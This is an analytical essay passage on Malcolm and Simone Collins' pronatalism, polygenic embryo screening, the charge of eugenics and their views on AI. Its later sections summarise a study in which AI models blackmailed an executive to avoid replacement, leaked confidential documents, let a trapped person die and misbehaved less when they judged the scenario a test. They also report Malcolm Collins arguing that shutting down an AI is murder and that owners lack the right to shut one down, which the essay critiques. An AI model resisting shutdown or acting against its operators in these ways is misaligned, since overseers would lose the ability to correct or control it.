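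Disease scores have similar limits. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* puts their usual accuracy at 0.6 to 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is the probability that a random person with the disease scores higher than a random person without it. People with the highest and lowest scores can still differ several-fold in risk, but one couple's embryos will seldom have scores that far apart.

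Screening would do little about the national decline in intelligence that Malcolm fears. At the Icelandic rate, a population's average IQ would fall by about 0.9 points per 30-year generation. If screening adds 2.8 points per child, parents would have to use it for about a third of all births to keep the average from falling. Screening requires IVF, which accounts for only a few percent of American births.

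### What professional bodies recommend

Medical societies advise against polygenic embryo screening. The president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said that her organisation did not recommend it for clinical use (Medical Xpress, 2024). In a December 2025 press release, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not offer it at this time (ASRM, 2025). The accompanying ethics opinion, ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), rejects selection for nonmedical traits outright, which would cover the Collinses' use of IQ scores. In Europe, the reproductive medicine society ESHRE backed a 2021 statement by human geneticists that called the clinical use of polygenic scores to select embryos unproven and unethical.

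ESHRE's main scientific objection is that the margin of error is too wide for predictions about individuals. That is true and a good reason to distrust any company that promises a particular result, but it is a weaker reason for a couple already going through IVF to ignore the scores. They have to choose an embryo somehow, and a weak prediction is better than none if it costs little and they understand how weak it is.

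### The charge of eugenics

Critics call the Collinses' embryo screening eugenics. The Conversation argued in 2024 that pronatalism is really about who reproduces, and gave the couple's screening for disability and intelligence as an example. Part of the dispute is over the definition of eugenics. Malcolm defines it as a state or social group "attempting to force genetic choices on an entire population", which excludes anything parents choose freely. Jonathan Anomaly, an advocate of screening, willingly calls it "liberal eugenics" and cites an older definition that covers any use of heredity to improve the human race. The Collinses' screening fits the older definition but not Malcolm's, and neither definition settles whether it is wrong.

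Their rejection of coercion seems sincere. Malcolm had little reason to be careful when he told HOPE not hate's undercover reporter that he would never persuade the general population to fix falling IQ and did not think there was an ethical way to do it.

They also have a reasonable answer on race. They told Clearer Thinking that conservative Christians and Jews have resisted falling birth rates better than anyone else, so people of their own background would gain the most if nobody acted. The groups they fear will vanish include Parsis, Jains and Koreans. But Malcolm told the Australian outlet Mercator that daily reminders that people like you might be "replaced" strongly motivate people to have children. This comes uncomfortably close to treating a racist conspiracy theory as useful.

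The Collinses are least convincing when they claim not to mind who has children. Simone wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they "aren't working to ensure 'the right' people have kids". Yet Malcolm complained in a 2024 podcast that "the dumb ones" would make up a growing share of the population, which fits his earlier remarks about targeting the elite. Lillian Tara, then chief executive of Pronatalist.org, described her work with the couple as eugenics three times on a call with HOPE not hate's reporter. The Collinses probably prefer that some groups have more children, without wanting to force anybody.

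An appeal to parental choice also leaves out families who cannot afford screening. UC Davis Letters & Science Magazine cites prices of up to $50,000 for services that include IQ screening. At current accuracy, this screening gives rich families very little benefit, but the inequality will matter more if the scores keep improving and the price does not fall.

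## AI as a danger and as an ally

The Collinses' forecasts span several generations, and advanced AI may arrive long before most of what they predict would happen. They acknowledged this in 2022, when they wrote that demographic collapse will not matter if nobody solves the alignment problem. Malcolm Collins repeated the condition on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, where he called collapsing birth rates "probably a big deal (assuming we solve AI alignment)".

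### Which threat comes first

A LessWrong reader replied that advanced AI would quickly make birth rates irrelevant whether or not it is aligned, because aligned AI would fix such long-term problems and misaligned AI would make them pointless. Birth rates would then matter only if advanced AI arrives late.

The reply is right about most of the economic case, which depends on a shortage of workers, but it is less convincing about culture. An AI that does what people want would still let them decide how many children to have, so a small group like the Parsis could keep shrinking in a very rich world. But even at a fertility rate of 0.9, a community takes generations to disappear, and it would have a lot of help in the meantime, so the problem would be much less urgent.

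Pronatalism is therefore partly a bet that advanced AI will come too late to replace missing workers. Someone who puts the chance of that at 20% should give the economic case about a fifth of the weight it would have without AI. That can still justify some pronatalist work, much as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

The Collinses do not seem to have ranked the two threats again since 2022, but they have become much more favourable to AI. In an episode of 7 September 2023, they discussed Malcolm's theory that developers should speed up work on artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental tasks. He argued that AI becomes safer as it advances, because it has less reason to fear people and its values move closer to human ones. He and Simone debated how likely a superintelligent AI was to wipe out humanity.

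If Malcolm is right, delaying AI is harmful because it prolongs the period when AI is immature and leaves countries short of workers. If he is wrong, rushing its development leaves less time to solve a problem that the couple say could make the rest of their work pointless.

### The dispute with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) to have goals alien to ours and to kill everyone in pursuit of them. Malcolm has argued with him about AI safety and gave his account of the argument in a 2023 episode, *Malcolm Got in a Heated Argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky at a Party*.

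Both sides agree that nobody designs a modern AI in detail. Simone says that humanity "discovered" AI, because engineers fed data into fairly simple algorithms and intelligence emerged. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, describes AIs as grown rather than crafted. The two sides disagree about what kind of mind this process produces.

Soares explained his side on Clearer Thinking by comparing AI training to human appetite. Someone watching early humans eat the foods around them might have concluded that they wanted a healthy diet. A feast on honeycomb would have hinted at a sweet tooth, but the gap between what people wanted and what was good for them became obvious only once they were clever enough to make new foods. Training an AI may go the same way. Many different drives can produce good behaviour while an AI has few options, but they lead to different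 behaviour when it has more.

Malcolm Collins thinks language models and human minds work alike. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and he argues that the brain also works by prediction. This is a version of predictive coding, a prominent theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. He cites a 2021 study in which people's brains anticipated the next word of natural speech hundreds of milliseconds before they heard it. Another study he cites used language models to predict nearly all the explainable variation in people's neural responses to sentences. He concludes that the best way to predict what an AI will do is to ask what a person would do in its place.

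These studies are decent evidence that brains and language models process sentences in similar ways, but they did not measure what either wants. A novelist can predict what a murderer will say without wanting to kill anyone, and a language model can presumably do the same. Malcolm also says that AIs lack our biological drives towards pleasure, and he counts this in their favour. He concedes quite a lot to Yudkowsky here, because affection and sympathy are biological too, and are a large part of why people with power over others often spare them.

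Even an AI with a fully human character might be dangerous. Malcolm himself points out that people cannot copy themselves nearly as fast as an AI can. Human laws and customs work on people who have one body each and roughly similar abilities, and people have often treated much weaker groups badly.

The other part of Malcolm's case is "utility convergence", his proposal that intelligences come to share the same values and even a similar internal structure as they advance. He offers this as an alternative to instrumental convergence, an idea AI safety researchers often discuss, which holds that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay running and gather resources. In support, he cites experiments in which teaching a model to write bad code also made it behave immorally in other contexts. Those results suggest that a model's good habits are connected but also, less reassuringly, that a small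 mistake in training can spoil its whole character.

Malcolm describes today's chatbots better than Yudkowsky does, since people can often follow their reasoning easily. But Yudkowsky's prediction is about systems with far more options than people have, so the resemblance between people and current models does little to test it.

### The blackmail study

The Collinses' favourite evidence was Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers in a simulated company. Each model controlled an email account. In the main test, its goal was to support American industrial competitiveness, and the company's emails showed that an executive planned to replace it at 5 p.m. that day with a model that had a more global focus. Other emails showed that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to blackmail him, but the researchers deliberately left it no other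 way to achieve its goal.

Collins and Collins read out one model's reasoning, which listed five options. The two harmless ones were to do nothing and to ask the executive for a professional discussion. The model rejected the discussion because there was too little time, and sent a veiled threat with a seven-minute deadline.

The researchers then separated the two pressures. In one version, the model had no assigned goal to defend, and its replacement would have the same priorities but perform better. In another, the company guaranteed that it would not shut down or restrict the model, but a new executive was abandoning the model's goal. Someone claiming to represent a rival firm that shared the model's goal emailed to ask for confidential blueprints. The table gives the results for four models, as Malcolm read them out.

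| Model | Blackmail, with both pressures | Blackmail, replacement only | Leaked documents, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |

In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room, and the model could cancel the alert that would have brought help. Most models were willing to let him die, though Anthropic described the setup as contrived. Malcolm said that models were less likely to kill when they thought they were in a test. The paper made that comparison for blackmail. Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real and in about 7% of those where it stated that it was a test.

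The Collinses think these models behaved as people would. Simone compares them to someone acting in self-defence against a killer, and Malcolm says that from an AI's point of view a shutdown is murder. He also argues that restricting an AI's autonomy is dangerous in itself, and that people who publicly call for an end to AI are making an enemy of something that will soon be powerful.

The study does list restrictions on autonomy among the threats that can trigger harmful behaviour. But Malcolm claims that many models treat restriction as equivalent to murder, and the blackmail rates he cites for this are the same for each model as in the main test, including 96% for Claude and 79% for DeepSeek. He probably read out the results for replacement a second time.

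The comparison with murder is also doubtful, because it is not clear whether a shutdown is more like death or dismissal, and death warrants far more resistance. Most employees do not resort to blackmail when they hear that a better candidate will replace them. Malcolm describes another AI as desperately trying to prove its worth when its fellow agents were about to vote it out of a group project. He also says that an AI's identity lies in its memories rather than in the model that runs them. If so, a company could avoid the threat by passing the old system's memories on to the new one, without giving either system more autonomy.

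The last column of the table is the hardest for the Collinses to explain. The models in that column were safe from shutdown and would not have gained influence in the company from the leak, so they had nothing of their own to defend. But Gemini 2.5 Pro still leaked the documents every time. So leaving AIs alone would not be enough to keep people safe from them. Companies would also have to never change direction in a way that conflicted with an AI's instructions.

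Malcolm welcomes this result, because an AI that holds to its goal could refuse to help a company that turns evil. But the company in the test had only changed its commercial strategy, and the model had no proof that the rival's email was genuine. Malcolm recognises that outsiders could exploit such a model with a forged message. The result also counts against utility convergence. Favouring American industry is hardly a universal value, and the models pursued it because someone had told them to.

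The study also does not establish Malcolm's claim that AIs care more about survival as they advance. He points out that Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never blackmailed to avoid replacement and attributes this to its age, but it came out only three months before Claude Opus 4. Qwen3-235B, another model he lists as rarely blackmailing, came out in the same month as GPT-4.1, which blackmailed 80% of the time in the main test. Differences in training seem a more likely explanation than age.

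### The Covenant of the Sons of Man

The Collinses propose countering dangerous AI by forming an alliance with other AIs. Malcolm reasons that an AI that rapidly improves itself and seizes control would threaten weaker AIs as much as people, so people and weaker AIs share an interest in stopping it. Any human or AI may join the Covenant of the Sons of Man, which protects every intelligence that descends from humanity or human technology. That would include "uplifted" animals, whose intelligence people had artificially raised.

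Members of the pact pledge to protect one another's ability to live and act independently, but they lose that protection if their actions would eventually take away the independence of others. Malcolm's main example is an AI that copies itself without limit, which would count as a defector even if it professed loyalty to the pact. He told Simone that such a group must be "eradicated". She preferred only to withhold support, and he then spoke of constraining it. He imagines a worldwide network of AI agents that would detect and block defectors, including human researchers who build dangerous systems.

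The Covenant would also limit what owners can do. Malcolm says that a company that creates an autonomous AI has no right to shut it down unless the AI is actively harming the company's interests. He would merge the memories of several such AIs into one to keep them from piling up. He also wants to offer AIs that fear restriction a refuge on the couple's servers, provided they take the pledge and can pay for their hosting.

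In February 2026 the Collinses put the pact into a religious tract addressed to AIs, as part of their religion, Techno-Puritanism. They may have done so because, on their general account of religion, an AI would need a reason to keep its pledge once it could gain from breaking it, just as parents need a reason to have large families. There is some precedent for influencing AIs through written doctrine, since Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution that sets out how it should act. But Anthropic wrote the constitution for that purpose and controls the training. A tract on the internet is a tiny part of a model's training data, and the model's developer can later train it to behave quite differently.

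A pledge is also very hard to verify, because a language model can produce one on request. Observing its behavior helps only if the model cannot detect when people are watching. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when its output stated that it was in a test.

Malcolm's theory of identity makes verification even harder. He notes that a user can switch from one company's model to another's mid-task, and the new model will continue from the same history without detecting the change. An AI could therefore remember taking the pledge while running on a model with quite different inclinations from the one that took it.

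The members might also agree among themselves to act at humanity's expense. Human alliances are partly protected from this because their members have different interests and make different mistakes. Many of the Covenant's AI members would be copies of a few models, so if one decided that the pledge allowed it to act against people, the rest might well decide the same. The rule on shutdowns gives them an excuse to do so. The company in Anthropic's study wanted to replace a working AI with a better one, which would apparently break the Covenant and give the Covenant's AI members grounds to intervene against the company.

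A much stronger AI is a different problem, because an alliance can restrain only AIs that its members can overpower together. Simone notes that Yudkowsky's book also predicts that a superintelligence would see other AIs as threats and try to stop them. Yudkowsky expects the superintelligence to win, whereas Malcolm hopes that a large network will form before any single AI becomes much stronger than the rest. An ambitious AI has good reason to join the network while it is weak, because membership protects it and it can leave once it is strong.

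The rule against unlimited copying is the most promising part of the proposal. Others can observe copying, at least where they can inspect the computers involved, so enforcing the rule does not require knowing what an AI really wants. Human authorities could adopt it without adopting the rest of the Covenant or limiting their own power to shut AIs down.

### RFAB.ai and the refused grant

The Collinses are building the kind of AIs they hope will join them as allies. Their website RFAB.ai began with interactive stories, and Malcolm is working on agents that would run continuously, with their own personalities, interests and memories. He wants them to be able to read and post online, make phone calls and take paid work. Simone says an AI with a life of its own would be better company, whether as an employee or a romantic partner.

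By Malcolm's account, the couple applied for an AI grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had backed Pronatalist.org in 2022. The fund asked what safety precautions they would take. Malcolm replied that he would take them only if they got the grant, because he wanted to release the work quickly, and the fund turned them down. His candour is to his credit, but the refusal was reasonable. Malcolm presents his agents as a defence against reckless AI development, but by making precautions conditional on funding, he was giving in to the same pressure to hurry that the fund's supporters worry about in larger companies.

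### Geoffrey Miller's case for stopping

Malcolm says that he and Simone are in the same position as AIs, because the people who want to destroy AI also hate genetically enhanced humans. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, is a counterexample. He accepts gradual genetic selection to make people a little healthier or smarter, and does not object to screening embryos with polygenic scores. But he wants to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide, and puts the chance that it would cause human extinction at well over 50%.

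Miller made his case to the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. Most of his speech was about what would happen if humanity survived. He argued that machines would take every job, including new ones, because they could learn them faster than people. Families would then depend on payments from governments and AI companies that might not last. He also predicted that young people who grew used to an attentive AI partner would find no human worth marrying.

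That last prediction is a serious problem for a pronatalist who is building AI companions. If people substitute AI companions for spouses, RFAB.ai and its competitors could lower the birth rates that the Collinses want to raise. Miller accepts some uses of AI in relationships and advises Keeper, which makes matchmaking software for people who want marriage and children. He distinguishes narrow tools that help people find each other from general systems that could take a partner's place.

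His plan for a halt relies on treaties, strict regulation and moral stigma against developers. He compares America and China to two drivers racing off the same cliff, and says neither country would be tempted to break a ban once both understood the danger. This is too optimistic, because a government that thought it could control a superintelligence would still be tempted to build one in secret. A ban would need inspections that could find hidden projects before they succeeded.

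Still, Malcolm's own warnings give people a reason to support Miller. If AIs will retaliate against those who criticise or restrict them, the safest time to stop building more powerful ones is before they can retaliate. A successful halt would also leave rich countries ageing with no superintelligence to do the work, the only future in which the LessWrong reader thought birth rates would still matter.
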